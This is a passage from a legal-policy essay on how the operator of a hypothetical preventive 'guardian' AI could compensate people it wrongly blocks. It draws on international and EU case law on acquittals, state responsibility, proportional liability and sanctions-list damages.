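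The majority's test from 2011 would suit false predictions better than any test of innocence, because the researcher cannot prove what he would have done next year. He may be able to prove to a court, with evidence, that someone else wrote the angry messages and that no careful guardian would have stopped him without them.

An operator that insisted on proof of innocence would also face the objection that the Human Rights Committee made in *Dumont v. Canada* (2010). A Canadian court had overturned Dumont's conviction because the victim had come to doubt who the attacker was, but Canada would not pay him until he proved he was innocent. Canada also had no procedure for reopening the investigation and perhaps finding the real attacker. The Committee decided that Canada had denied him an effective remedy, partly because it lacked such a procedure and partly because his civil claim had gone on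 for nine years. A guardian's operator would be in a weaker position than Canada, because the guardian's block would be why the proof did not exist.

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, has an even stricter rule for those it acquits. The first two paragraphs of Article 85 of its founding treaty largely repeat the Covenant's two provisions. Under the third, the judges may, but need not, compensate an acquitted person in exceptional circumstances, if they find "conclusive facts" showing "a grave and manifest miscarriage of justice". Three acquitted men have sought compensation under this paragraph, and the Court has refused all three.

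Mathieu Ngudjolo, accused of leading a militia in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, spent nearly five years in custody. In 2015 the judges told him that to be compensated he had to show a "certain and undeniable" miscarriage of justice, for example a wrongful prosecution, that clearly violated his fundamental rights and seriously harmed him. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the same country, spent ten years in custody before appeal judges acquitted him in 2018. He asked for more than €68 million, including €12 million for the detention and €42.4 million for damage to his property, according to International Justice Monitor. The judges refused in May 2020, holding that the treaty's drafters had not meant to give people a right to compensation merely for time in custody before an acquittal, however long.

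The third was Charles Blé Goudé, a politician from Côte d'Ivoire, who spent nearly five years in detention and then, after his acquittal, could not leave The Hague. He claimed €819,300, or €300 for each of 2,731 days. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on Mr Blé Goudé’s request for compensation* (2022) shows how much prosecutors can get wrong without giving a right to payment under a conduct test. The judges accepted that the prosecutors had made mistakes, that their internal review seemed deficient and that they might have suffered from "tunnel vision". They refused the claim because they saw no evidence of bad faith and did not think the errors were serious enough to have compromised the proper administration of justice. At its present daily rate, Germany would have paid roughly €130,000 for the detention alone, without any inquiry into the prosecutors' conduct.

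If prosecutors with tunnel vision can pass a conduct test, a superintelligent guardian would almost always pass it, and its victims would get nothing.

### A thousand blocks

Suppose a guardian blocks 1,000 people, and each block has a correctly estimated 95% chance of being right. About 50 of those people are innocent, and they lose an average of €1 million each. These mistakes are all false predictions, so nobody can tell which people are innocent.

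| Rule | Operator pays | Each innocent person gets | Each plotter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct test | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outcome test, if the innocent could be identified | €50 million | €1 million | Nothing |
| Equal payment to everyone | €50 million | €50,000 | €50,000 |

Under the conduct test, nobody is paid because the operator did nothing wrong. The outcome test creates a debt of €50 million with nobody to collect it. Asking people to prove their innocence would not help much. If the 50 succeeded at the same rate as the British applicants, only about two would be paid. All 50 would fail even the Law Commission's easier standard, because each claimant starts with a 5% chance of being innocent and must raise it above 50%.

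The German approach would instead pay everyone whom the state could not convict. Suppose prosecutors can convict 600 of the 950 plotters for what they had already done, such as buying equipment or recruiting helpers. The other 350 plotters and all 50 innocent people would receive full compensation. If the plotters' losses were similar to those of the innocent people, the total would be €400 million. The cost is so high because a guardian often steps in before anyone has committed a crime that a prosecutor could prove.

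Paying each of the 1,000 people €50,000 would cost as much as the innocent people lost. But €47.5 million of it would go to plotters, and each innocent person would still be €950,000 short. In general, if a block has a probability *p* of being right and the average loss is *L*, the equal payment is (1 − *p*) × *L*, and plotters receive a share *p* of the money. If the guardian acts on slight suspicion, as at Bostrom's 1% threshold, each of 100 people would receive €990,000, and 99% of the money would reach the innocent.

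Lord Brown's argument depends on the same figure, and is persuasive when 950 of 1,000 people are guilty but very weak when one in 100 is. Parliament seems to have recognised this in the Post Office affair, where most of those convicted were probably innocent. It annulled the convictions as a group, and ministers accepted that a few guilty people would benefit.

The equal payment is a form of proportional liability, in which a defendant pays according to the probability that it caused the harm. Suppose pollution from a factory raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 120. The chance that the factory caused any particular patient's cancer is only one in six, so under the ordinary rule every claim fails, and the factory pays nothing for 20 cancers. The American law professor David Rosenberg argued in 1984 that in such cases every patient should receive a proportionate share. The operator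 of a guardian is in the same position as the factory. If the 1,000 cases are independent, the number of innocent people is almost certainly between 30 and 70, yet the operator could defeat each of their claims individually.

Courts have accepted this idea only in part. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let women who blamed their illnesses on a drug their mothers had taken hold its manufacturers liable in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which firm had made which pills. A guardian's case differs because everyone knows who imposed the block, and the doubt is about whether it wronged the claimant. The Agent Orange litigation is closer to that situation. In 1984 the makers of this herbicide, which the US military had sprayed in Vietnam, settled with veterans for $180 million. Nobody could say which veterans it had made ill,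 so disabled veterans and the families of those who had died received money without proving the cause. The payments averaged about $3,800.

English judges have been more reluctant to award damages in proportion to the chance that a mistake caused the harm. In *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed for five days to notice a boy's hip injury. There was a 75% chance that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment, so the trial judge awarded him damages for a quarter of his loss. The House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned the award because the delay had probably made no difference. In 2006 the Lords did accept proportional liability for a cancer caused by asbestos, so each negligent employer owed only its own share. Many of those employers no longer existed, which left dying workers with only part of their compensation. Within three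 months, Parliament made each negligent employer liable for the whole loss.

If the operator pays all 1,000 people, it also gives €50,000 each to 950 people who were going to attempt mass murder, and some of them might spend it on a second attempt. No government could defend that for long. None of the cases above raised this problem. When the factory pays a patient whose cancer had another cause, for example, the money still goes to someone who is ill.

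Yet refusing to pay anyone because 95% of them are guilty is also hard to defend. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar case in 1977. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and there is no record of who they were. Any spectator chosen at random probably didn't pay, so on the balance of probabilities the organiser could win a claim for the ticket price against every one of them, including the 499 who had already paid. Most people think this would be unjust. One explanation is that the probability is the same for every spectator, whether or not he paid, so it isn't evidence about him in particular. A guardian's estimate may be better evidence if it draws on the person's own purchases and messages. But if it is based mostly on how closely people resemble earlier plotters, the 50 innocent people are in the same position as the spectators who paid.

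Paying someone 5% of their losses would also reveal, to anyone who knew the formula, that the guardian had estimated a 95% chance that they were a plotter. The European Court of Human Rights does not allow authorities to suggest that a person is guilty to the criminal standard after an acquittal or a dropped case, so an operator in Europe would have to be careful about how it explained the payment.

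A better arrangement would exclude proven plotters first and divide the money among the rest. If prosecutors convict 600 people, the remaining 400 include all 50 who are innocent, and €50 million gives each of them €125,000 instead of €50,000. If prosecutors convict 900, each of the remaining 100 receives €500,000. The total cost stays the same, and every conviction moves money from plotters to innocent people. Anyone who could show that the guardian had relied on a wrong fact would leave the pool and receive full compensation. The operator could also borrow the German rule about people who bring a measure on themselves. A man who had bought the equipment and chosen a target would then get nothing, and no court would have to guess whether he would have lost his nerve the night before.

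## What full reparation consists of

Once an operator has decided whom to pay, it has to work out what would put things right. International law sets a demanding standard, which comes from a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia. Poland took over the factory in 1922, shortly after acquiring the area from Germany. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled that the takeover broke a treaty between the two countries, and Germany claimed money for the two companies that had owned and run the plant. In 1928 the court held that reparation must "as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and put the victim in the position it would probably have been in if the act had never happened.

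If the wrongdoer cannot return the thing, it has to pay what the thing is worth, plus damages for any loss that returning it would not have covered. The International Law Commission describes this as the traditional position on compensation. The court never set an amount for the factory. It asked experts to work out what the factory was worth in 1922 and what it would have been worth in 1928 under its old owners, but Germany and Poland settled before the experts had finished.

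The choice between those two dates also matters to the vaccine laboratory. On the day before the freeze, it had money in the bank and a good chance of winning a contract. Returning the money on day 91 doesn't restore that chance, because the customer has signed with somebody else. Under the Chorzów rule, a court has to work out what position the laboratory would have been in on day 91 without the freeze. A superintelligent guardian could probably estimate this better than any judge, but the laboratory may not want to rely on another estimate from the guardian that froze its money.

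The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility break the rule down into separate duties. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. A parallel set, adopted in 2011, covers international organisations. Its article on compensation differs only in replacing "State" with "international organization", so in principle the United Nations would owe the laboratory the same as a state would. Both sets deal with wrongful acts, but an operator that pays because everyone gained from the guardian's protection, and not because it broke a rule, could still use them to decide what to repair.

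### Stopping the wrong and preventing another

Article 30 requires a state that is still breaking international law to stop. If the circumstances call for it, the state must also offer assurances or guarantees that it will not repeat the breach. An earlier draft counted these guarantees as a fourth form of reparation. James Crawford, who guided the articles through their final stages, proposed in his third report to the International Law Commission to group the guarantees with the duty to stop instead.

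To stop the wrong to the laboratory, the operator must lift the freeze as soon as it learns of the mistake. The duty to stop has no exception for cost.

Guarantees are harder to make convincing. In 1999 Arizona executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The United States apologised to Germany, but the ICJ held in 2001 that an apology was not enough where foreigners faced long detention or severe penalties. It did accept as a guarantee an American programme to inform police forces about the right, which included brochures and pocket cards.

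A guardian's operator could do much better than pocket cards. A police force that promises to improve has to retrain thousands of officers, and some will forget what they learned. The operator could correct the model that made the mistake, test it on the laboratory's case and thousands of similar ones, and deploy the new version everywhere the same afternoon.

This works when the guardian had its facts wrong, because a guardian that mistook a vaccine strain for a dangerous virus can learn to tell them apart. It works badly for a false prediction, like the one about the angry researcher, because the model may not be faulty. The operator could prevent such cases only by requiring more certainty before each block, which would let more plotters through. An honest operator would have to tell the researcher that the same thing will probably happen to somebody else.

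A victim would also struggle to check that the operator had made the promised correction, because publishing the details might show a real plotter what to avoid. An independent inspector could test the new version in private, and the laboratory could not reasonably expect more reassurance than that.

### Restitution and what nobody can give back

Article 31 sets out a general duty of full reparation for both material and moral injury, and Article 34 lists its three forms. Restitution, under Article 35, comes first. It only returns the victim to their position before the wrong, which is less than the Chorzów rule requires, so compensation has to cover the difference between that position and the one they would be in now without the wrong.

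Under Article 35, a state need not make restitution if it is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to what the victim would gain by getting restitution instead of money. The ICJ reached a comparable result in 2010, after Uruguay authorised a pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina without following the agreed notification procedure. The court refused Argentina's request to have the mill dismantled, because Uruguay had broken the procedural rules but not the rules on pollution.

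Restitution can include correcting records. In 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and circulated it internationally. The ICJ held two years later that the minister had been immune, and it ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant and inform every authority that had received it. The laboratory's director needs something similar, because lifting the accusation does little for him if his bank, his university and a visa office abroad still have it on file.

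A guardian that has wrongly accused someone could trace where the accusation had spread and send a correction to all those places at once, in every language, which no court or ministry can do. People would tend to believe the correction because of the guardian's good record, which also made the accusation damaging.

The guardian would need permission to correct other people's records. If it has authority only to prevent catastrophes, it should not alter a bank's files or a newspaper's archive, and most people would be right to fear one that did. It could send the correction and leave the bank to act on it. It also should not claim more than it knows. If it was wrong about what was in a freezer, it can announce that there was never a weapon. After a false prediction, it cannot truthfully announce that the researcher would never have acted. It could still help anyone in that position a great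 deal by publishing the fact that it stops people on a 1% chance.

Some losses cannot be undone. Cell cultures die if nobody feeds them for 90 days, and a laboratory cannot publish first once a rival has done so. Nothing can bring back a patient who died waiting for the vaccine, or give Victor Nealon back the 17 years he spent in prison. According to the United Nations commentary, when one form of reparation is unavailable, the others, especially compensation, become more important. This is sensible, but the patient's family may still feel that compensation is the wrong thing for the operator to offer.

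### Compensation, satisfaction, interest and the victim's own part

Compensation under Article 36 covers any damage that a court can assess in money, including loss of profits "insofar as it is established". It cannot be punitive, so the laboratory would receive the same compensation for the same losses even if the operator had been reckless.

The article excludes moral damage to a state, meaning an affront to its dignity. As Oyarzábal pointed out in his July 2026 statement to the Commission, human rights courts routinely award money for a person's suffering. The director could therefore seek compensation for distress, while a government offended by the raid on one of its national laboratories could seek only satisfaction for the affront.

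Article 37 lets satisfaction take any form that fits the case, as long as it is not disproportionate, or humiliating to the state that gives it. States sometimes combine it with money. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing a photographer. The next year, the UN Secretary-General ruled that France should formally apologise to New Zealand and pay it $7 million.

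An apology written by the guardian would require no sacrifice from anyone, however well it read. The director would probably prefer a short public apology from the person in charge of the operator, made to roughly the same audience that heard the accusation. He might also want an explanation of how the mistake happened, which the operator could usually provide without revealing anything useful to a plotter.

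Under Article 38, interest makes up for late payment. It is due when full reparation requires it and runs from the day the wrongdoer should have paid until the day it does. If the operator took two years to repay the laboratory's €600,000, simple interest at 6% would add €72,000. Over longer periods, the method of calculating interest can affect the total more than the original loss does. Oyarzábal gave the example of *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica*, in which Costa Rica took a property worth $4.15 million. The tribunal compounded the interest, so that interest itself earned interest, and its award 22 years later came to about $16 million, most of it interest. Simple interest at a similar rate would have brought the total to only about $10 million. He doubted whether compounding, which investment tribunals borrowed from commercial practice, suits claims against states. Compounding would often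 suit the laboratory's claim, because a firm without its own money has to borrow, and banks charge compound interest.

Article 39 reduces reparation if the victim contributed to the injury deliberately or through negligence. In 2012 an investment tribunal cut an American oil company's damages against Ecuador by 25% because the company had transferred part of its rights in an oil field without the government's approval. The laboratory might lose a similar share if it had mislabelled its freezers, but it should lose nothing for working with pathogens, which is its job. Victims must also take reasonable steps to limit their losses, but an operator that has frozen a firm's accounts has little basis for objecting that the firm did not rent temporary premises when the firm could not pay for them.

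### Two awards by the International Court of Justice

The ICJ has seldom had to calculate compensation under these rules. It awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Later cases give more guidance on how to arrive at a figure than that judgment, which gives almost none, according to a paper by Mārtiņš Paparinskis for the International Law Commission.

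Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean, had lived in the Congo for 32 years and managed two companies there. He was trying to recover large debts from the state and from oil companies when the authorities detained him for a total of 72 days in 1995 and 1996, and then expelled him. Guinea sued on his behalf. The ICJ found that the detentions and the expulsion were unlawful, and in 2012 it awarded $95,000 of the roughly $11.6 million Guinea had asked for.

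Most of the award, $85,000, was for non-material damage. The judges did not need specific evidence of Diallo's suffering, because unlawful detention without charge inevitably causes some. They set the amount by what seemed fair. They added $10,000 for the contents of his flat, although nobody had shown what the inventoried items were worth.

The court awarded him nothing for lost earnings. Guinea said that he had been making $25,000 a month from his companies, but it produced no bank statements or tax records, and there were signs that both companies had almost stopped trading. A few months before his arrest, an official had certified him as temporarily destitute so that he could bring a lawsuit without paying the fees. According to Oyarzábal, Judge Yusuf thought that the court should have awarded something, because judges who are satisfied that a loss occurred can estimate it fairly without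 exact proof of the amount.

The companies themselves got nothing, because they were Congolese and Guinea could not claim for them. A vaccine laboratory would face the same obstacle if its own state ran the guardian, because no other government could take up its case. If a director was foreign, that person's government might still claim for the director personally.

In *Congo v. Uganda*, the ICJ held in 2005 that Uganda had unlawfully invaded the Congo, occupied the district of Ituri, abused civilians and looted natural resources. Negotiations over payment failed, so the court set the amount in 2022. It awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for natural resources, or $325 million altogether.

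The evidence was thin because the events were about two decades old and the war had destroyed many records. The Congo blamed Uganda for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the judges thought the evidence pointed to between 10,000 and 15,000. They set a "global sum" for each category of harm, within the range that the evidence made possible, rather than valuing each death separately. They also reversed the burden of proof for Ituri. Because Uganda had controlled the district, it had to show that it had not caused a particular injury there.

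| Case | Claimed | Awarded | Share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diallo (2012) | $11.6 million | $95,000 | 0.8% |
| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, damage to a wetland (2018) | $6.7 million | $379,000 | 6% |
| Congo v. Uganda (2022) | More than $11 billion | $325 million | 3% |

Claimants have an incentive to ask for too much, so the low percentages don't prove that the court awarded too little. About half of the Congo's claim was for damage to its economy as a whole, and the judges rejected that part because the link between the damage and Uganda's conduct was not clear enough.

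The awards are more troubling when compared with each other. If the whole $225 million for harm to people had gone to the families of the dead, each family would have received between $15,000 and $22,500, and the sum also had to cover rape, injury, child soldiers and displacement. Diallo received more than four times the higher figure. In his case, Judge Greenwood had stressed that awards should be just in comparison with one another, and these two do not obviously meet that standard.

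A guardian's operator could easily repeat the pattern, paying properly for one well-documented mistake and very little per person for a mistake that affected thousands. The rule for Ituri would help because the operator, like Uganda in the occupied district, would have had control, and it would also have far better records than its victims.

### What the International Law Commission is working on

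Paparinskis, the special rapporteur for the Commission's project on compensation, drafts its reports. His first is dated 10 March 2026, and the Commission debated it in July. Much of the disagreement Oyarzábal described in the debate was about whether one set of rules can cover harm to investors, torture victims and polluted rivers. Oyarzábal thought it could not, and wanted compensation to depend on which obligation the state had broken.

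Tribunals word the test for causation differently. The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrong and the damage. Some investment tribunals ask whether the damage was foreseeable, and others look for a "proximate cause". The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission concluded that the choice of words often made no difference to the result. Oyarzábal suggested that the International Law Commission should stop searching for the perfect wording and explain when each factor matters and how much proof it needs.

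The wording of the legal test could matter a great deal with a guardian. When a bank closes the director's personal account, the operator can argue that the bank made its own decision and that the harm was indirect, but it can hardly argue that a superintelligence failed to foresee the harm. If foreseeability were the only test, the operator might have to pay for almost every consequence of a mistake, including some so remote that no human official would have thought of them.

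The debate over valuation centred on discounted cash flow, a method that forecasts the income an asset will produce and converts that income into its value today. Oyarzábal and at least two other members did not want the Commission to present this method as the general rule. Oyarzábal argued that it leaves out moral damage because it values the asset rather than the injury, and that it can count the same future profits twice.

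It can also produce enormous sums. In 2019 an investment tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay the Tethyan Copper Company about $5.8 billion, including interest, because a province had refused the company a mining licence. The company had spent roughly $220 million on the project and had not yet built the mine, but the tribunal included the value of the copper and gold it would have extracted over decades.

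Xuan Shao raises a different objection in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, arguing that methods like these contain choices about who deserves what, and that paying people for injuries according to their income can reinforce global inequality. This would come up often, because a guardian would act worldwide. If it wrongly barred two equally good researchers from work for a year, one in Basel and one in Dhaka, the researcher in Basel would receive many times more, because the Chorzów rule requires putting each of them back where they would have been without the wrong. An operator could soften this result by paying everyone the same amount for non-material damage.

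### Awards too large to pay

Pakistan received its bill in the same month that the International Monetary Fund approved a $6 billion loan to rescue its economy. Cases like this are why the Commission's project includes a safeguard against "crippling" compensation, which is the most disputed part of the project.

A 1996 draft of the articles provided that reparation must never deprive a population of its means of subsistence, but the International Law Commission dropped that sentence. The legal study *riddle wrapped in a mystery inside an enigma* notes that the final 2001 text has no proportionality limit and that compensation depends only on damage and causation. Paparinskis has questioned this for years, including in *Crippling Compensation in the International Law Commission and Investor–State Arbitration* (2021), and his first report proposes a safeguard.

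The argument for such a safeguard is that compensation can burden people who did nothing wrong. When a government breaks the law, the money can come out of schools and hospitals ten years later, harming children who were not born at the time. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, which held a discussion of an earlier Paparinskis paper, observed that the present rules for disputes with investors have no obvious place for considering whether an award would stop a state from providing basic public goods. Oyarzábal supports the safeguard and adds that the fear of huge awards can discourage governments from passing legitimate laws.

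However, the victim's loss is no smaller because the wrongdoer is poor. A limit based on ability to pay would give two people with the same injury different amounts depending on who had injured them, and it would give every defendant a reason to plead poverty. Brouwer (2024), in *A Fair (?) Quantification of Damages in Investor-State Arbitration Proceedings*, thinks that proposals to cap damages by a state's financial capacity raise more questions than improvements to valuation do. He suggests that other forums or existing tools may be better suited to the problem. If an award is excessive because the tribunal overvalued a mine that did not exist, correcting the valuation makes more sense than reducing the award because the state is poor.

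Courts have so far avoided deciding whether a state's economic condition should affect the amount it must pay. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission considered limiting its awards so that two very poor countries could still meet their people's basic needs, but found this unnecessary given the sums it had in mind. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the ICJ let Uganda pay in five yearly instalments of $65 million, and did not rule on the question because it was satisfied that Uganda could afford this.

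Paying in instalments seems a better first option than reducing the total, because it protects the population while preserving the victims' full claim. A court would need to reduce the total only if no realistic timetable could work.

Compensating one vaccine laboratory would never cripple a state, but compensation could do so if the guardian made the same mistake everywhere at once, which is more likely with one model than with thousands of independent officials. If it stopped 10,000 laboratories for 90 days and each wasted €600,000 in running costs, those costs alone would total €6 billion. A poor country that ran the guardian would then have a fair claim to more time to pay, and perhaps to a reduction. A company would not, because the safeguard exists to protect a population's basic needs, and a company has only shareholders, who accepted the risk when they invested.

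## Proving and pricing the loss: people wrongly placed on sanctions lists

Few victims of official mistakes win enough compensation to strain a government's budget. People wrongly placed on sanctions lists usually receive nothing, often because they cannot prove what the mistake cost them.

Sanctions lists are the closest existing parallel to a guardian AI's sanctions. Officials list people they suspect of financing terrorism, helping a nuclear programme or supporting a war. Banks must then freeze those people's money without waiting for a trial, because the aim is to prevent harm rather than punish it. Some of the suspicions prove unfounded, as did those about the vaccine laboratory.

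### Removal from the United Nations list

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to al-Qaida or Islamic State, and every member state must freeze their assets. Since 2010 anyone on the list has been able to petition an Ombudsperson, who questions governments, interviews the petitioner and reports to a committee of the Council's members. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or one member takes the matter to the Council itself.

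Most petitions for removal succeed. In *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, Malanjum (2024), the Ombudsperson at the time, counted 100 completed cases. Seventy had succeeded, taking 65 people and 28 organisations off the list, and 30 had failed. He also complained that his office was still not fully independent 14 years after it opened.

The 70 successful cases may include people who were rightly listed. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information today to justify the listing, so a man who belonged to al-Qaida can be removed from the list after he has left it. An innocent man is removed on the same basis, so he gets his money back but no finding that the Council was wrong about him, which is what he would most like to show his bank.

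He gets no compensation either, because the Ombudsperson has no power to award any and the Security Council has no known scheme for paying people it has listed by mistake. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent eleven years on the list before the committee removed him in 2012, without compensation. Under the same system, the vaccine laboratory would get its accounts back on day 91 but would bear the whole loss.

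### What a claimant has to prove in the EU

The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, decides who goes on the EU's own sanctions lists. Anyone listed can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and award damages, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice. To win damages, a claimant has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two.

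A lawful listing gives no right to damages, however much harm it causes. In September 2026 the General Court upheld the EU's sanctions on the Russian businessman Roman Abramovich and rejected his claim for non-material harm along with the rest of his case (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Some unlawful listings give no right to damages either. If the Council fails to explain its reasons properly, the court can annul the listing, but that failure does not by itself make the EU liable. The EU is liable only for a breach that an authority taking ordinary care would have avoided.

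In *Jannatian v Council* (2016), the EU General Court considered when a mistake becomes that serious. Mahmoud Jannatian was an Iranian who had spent his career in the energy sector. The Council listed him in 2008 as deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, a job he had left the year before, and kept him on the list for seven years. It argued that the listing was justified even though the stated reason was wrong, because his old job still created a risk that he would help the nuclear programme. The court rejected this argument because the Council had no evidence that he had kept any links with the organisation.

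The judges excused the original listing, since a person's situation can change between the day officials receive information and the day they act on it. But Jannatian challenged the listing in a lawsuit in 2013, and a careful authority would then have rechecked its facts. The Council did not, so the court found a sufficiently serious breach.

This reasoning would split a guardian's freeze into two periods. Suppose that on day 30 of a 90-day freeze, the laboratory sends the operator an inspector's report showing that its freezers hold only vaccine strains, and nobody acts on it. The error might be excusable for the first 30 days but much harder to excuse for the other 60, during which the laboratory wastes about €400,000 in running costs, especially as a superintelligent guardian could read the report in less than a second.

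Jannatian still received nothing. He had asked for only €40,000, partly to compensate for a travel ban that had kept him from visiting his daughter in Canada. The court said it had no jurisdiction over harm from the ban, a position the Court of Justice abandoned in another case in 2020. He had no proof that any bank transfer had failed. He did not mention his reputation until the hearing, which was too late, and he had no evidence that anyone had treated him differently. The court added that its finding of illegality would have been enough to repair any non-material harm.

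That last point is the least convincing part of the judgment. The court saw no sign that the listing had attracted more attention than the later finding would, but banks check sanctions lists every day and have little reason to read judgments about people who are no longer on them. Jannatian also had to pay his own legal costs, and someone facing the same costs might reasonably decide not to sue over a modest loss, even with a good case.

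### The €50,000 award

Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that worked on electrical power projects, was the first claimant to win damages in an EU sanctions case. In 2011 the Council listed it as a communications firm that had supplied equipment to an undeclared nuclear site at Fordow. The company replied that it was not a communications firm and had supplied nothing to the site. The Council's only evidence was a member state's proposal to list the company. The General Court annulled the listing in November 2014 (European Sanctions, *EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case*, 2014).

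The company had asked for €7.66 million plus interest, including €2 million for damage to its reputation. It received €50,000, about 0.7% of the claim, all of it for reputational damage. The judges accepted that an official EU statement linking a firm to nuclear proliferation can do serious harm, and that this one had changed how other businesses treated the company. Their only explanation for the €50,000 was that they had assessed the harm according to what seemed fair.

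The rest of the claim was for material damage. Banks had closed some of the company's accounts and suspended its payments in euros, European suppliers had stopped dealing with it, and it had been unable to carry out four contracts. The court awarded nothing for this. Both sides appealed, and in May 2017 the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals. It agreed that the company had not given "sufficiently precise information" about its losses or how the listing had directly caused them, according to the National Law Review's *European Court of Justice Judgment on Damages for Unlawful European Union Sanctions*.

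In July 2019, the General Court awarded €50,000 to Fulmen, an Iranian maker of electrical equipment that the Council had also linked to Fordow without evidence, and €71,000 to its chairman, Fereydoun Mahmoudian. Both awards were for non-material damage, and the court again rejected the claims for financial loss.

Claimants sanctioned over the war in Ukraine have done worse. In *Boguslayev v Council* (2025), the EU General Court annulled a decision to keep a man from Zaporizhzhia on the list and ordered the Council to pay his legal costs, but it dismissed his claim for damages. On 10 December 2025 the son of a Russian oil and gas tycoon lost his claim for more than €7.5 million, although the sanctions on him had been unlawful (Beaver, *Oligarch's Son Loses Claim For €7M Sanctions Compensation*, 2025). In June 2026 the General Court refused Gennady Timchenko, a Russian businessman, €1 million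 for moral harm. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) explains that he had claimed serious harm to his reputation without offering evidence of it.

Even an annulment may not get a person off the list. The General Court annulled sanctions against Alexander Pumpyanskiy on 2 April 2025, but the Council had already adopted a new decision against him on 15 March. His lawyers told Euronews (2025) that the new decision was no different from the annulled ones and that the Council should remove him at once. A guardian could make this problem much worse, because it could issue a new decision every day while a court took a year to review the first. An operator could prevent that by letting a successful appeal cover every later freeze that rests on the same facts.

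### Why financial losses are so hard to prove

EU courts award compensation only for loss that is "real and certain", and the claimant has to prove both that the loss happened and how large it was. A company under sanctions often cannot do this, because most of the damage comes from other people's decisions. A bank that closes the company's account may write only that it has reviewed the relationship, and a supplier may stop answering. The company then has to prove why these businesses acted as they did, even though they will no longer talk to it.

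A claimant also has to show what would have happened without the listing. The EU broadly restricted trade with Iran during those years, and the United States had its own restrictions, so an Iranian company that lost its European suppliers in 2011 might have lost many of them anyway. A laboratory seeking compensation would face the same problem if the guardian had frozen half the firms in its industry, because its customers might have left even if the laboratory itself had not been frozen.

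Lost profits are even harder to prove, because there are no records of sales that did not take place. The International Court of Justice also rejected Diallo's claim for lost earnings because records were missing.

In Safa Nicu's case the judges, rather perversely, put a figure on the company's reputation without any calculation but refused to put even a low one on contracts it could name. Strictness has a purpose, since claimants exaggerate and public money should not pay for imaginary contracts. But Judge Yusuf's objection in Diallo's case applies here too, because a cautious estimate of a real loss is almost certainly closer to the truth than zero.

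### Pricing the laboratory's loss

The vaccine laboratory has a simpler claim than most of these companies. Its 60% chance of winning the €2 million contract was worth €1.2 million. Adding the €600,000 in wasted running costs brings its total material loss to €1.8 million.

The operator's accountant would probably challenge the €600,000 first. The laboratory would have paid its rent and salaries with or without the freeze, so its loss is the 90 days of work that the money should have bought. The laboratory can fairly claim for that work alongside the contract if it had value of its own, such as experiments that staff now have to repeat, and the full €1.8 million assumes that it did. If the work's only purpose was to win the contract, the €1.2 million already includes its value, and counting it again would overpay the laboratory.

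The claim for the lost chance is legally riskier. The laboratory might not have won the contract, so a court that requires proof that the profit was certain can award nothing for it. The laboratory would then recover only €600,000, a third of its loss. Its best reply is that it certainly had a chance and lost it, much as the owner of a stolen lottery ticket has lost something even before the draw.

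Many courts accept this reply, at least in commercial cases. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), an English theatre manager ran a beauty contest in which 50 finalists were to compete for 12 acting jobs. One finalist missed her interview because he had not given her proper notice. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the Court of Appeal let her keep the £100 a jury had awarded for the lost opportunity. English courts still refuse to value a lost chance of avoiding physical injury, as in the case of the boy with the injured hip. But they generally do value a lost financial chance that depended on someone else's decision, as the laboratory's contract depended on the customer's.

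French courts have compensated lost chances since the nineteenth century. Under German law, the test is whether the profit was probable in the ordinary course of events, so a German court might find that a 60% chance meets it and award the whole €2 million. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case similar to the laboratory's in *INGSTEEL* (2024), a dispute over a Slovak tender for work on football stadiums. It held that national law may not rule out damages for the lost opportunity of an unlawfully excluded bidder. That judgment concerned public contracts, not sanctions, but it would be odd for the EU to require Slovakia to compensate lost chances while refusing to do so itself.

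| How the court treats the claim | Running costs | Contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the lost chance | €600,000 | €1.2 million | €1.8 million |
| Treats 60% as proof that the laboratory would have won | €600,000 | €2 million | €2.6 million |
| Pays only for certain losses | €600,000 | Nothing | €600,000 |
| Finds the evidence on both too imprecise | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Paying a laboratory for its lost chance of a contract never matches its actual loss, since it would have made either €2 million or nothing. It is still the best rule for an operator that will make many mistakes, because total payments come close to total losses. Suppose the guardian wrongly stops ten laboratories, each with a 60% chance of a €2 million gain. About six would have won their contracts, so the ten together lost about €12 million, and the operator pays them €12 million. If it instead paid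 in full whenever a contract was more likely than not, it would pay €20 million. With 40% chances, it would pay nothing for losses of about €8 million.

Someone still has to prove that the chance was 60%. The laboratory might show that it had won six of its last ten bids for similar work, or that it was one of two remaining bidders and had offered the lower price. Each percentage point is worth €20,000, so both sides have reason to dispute the figure.

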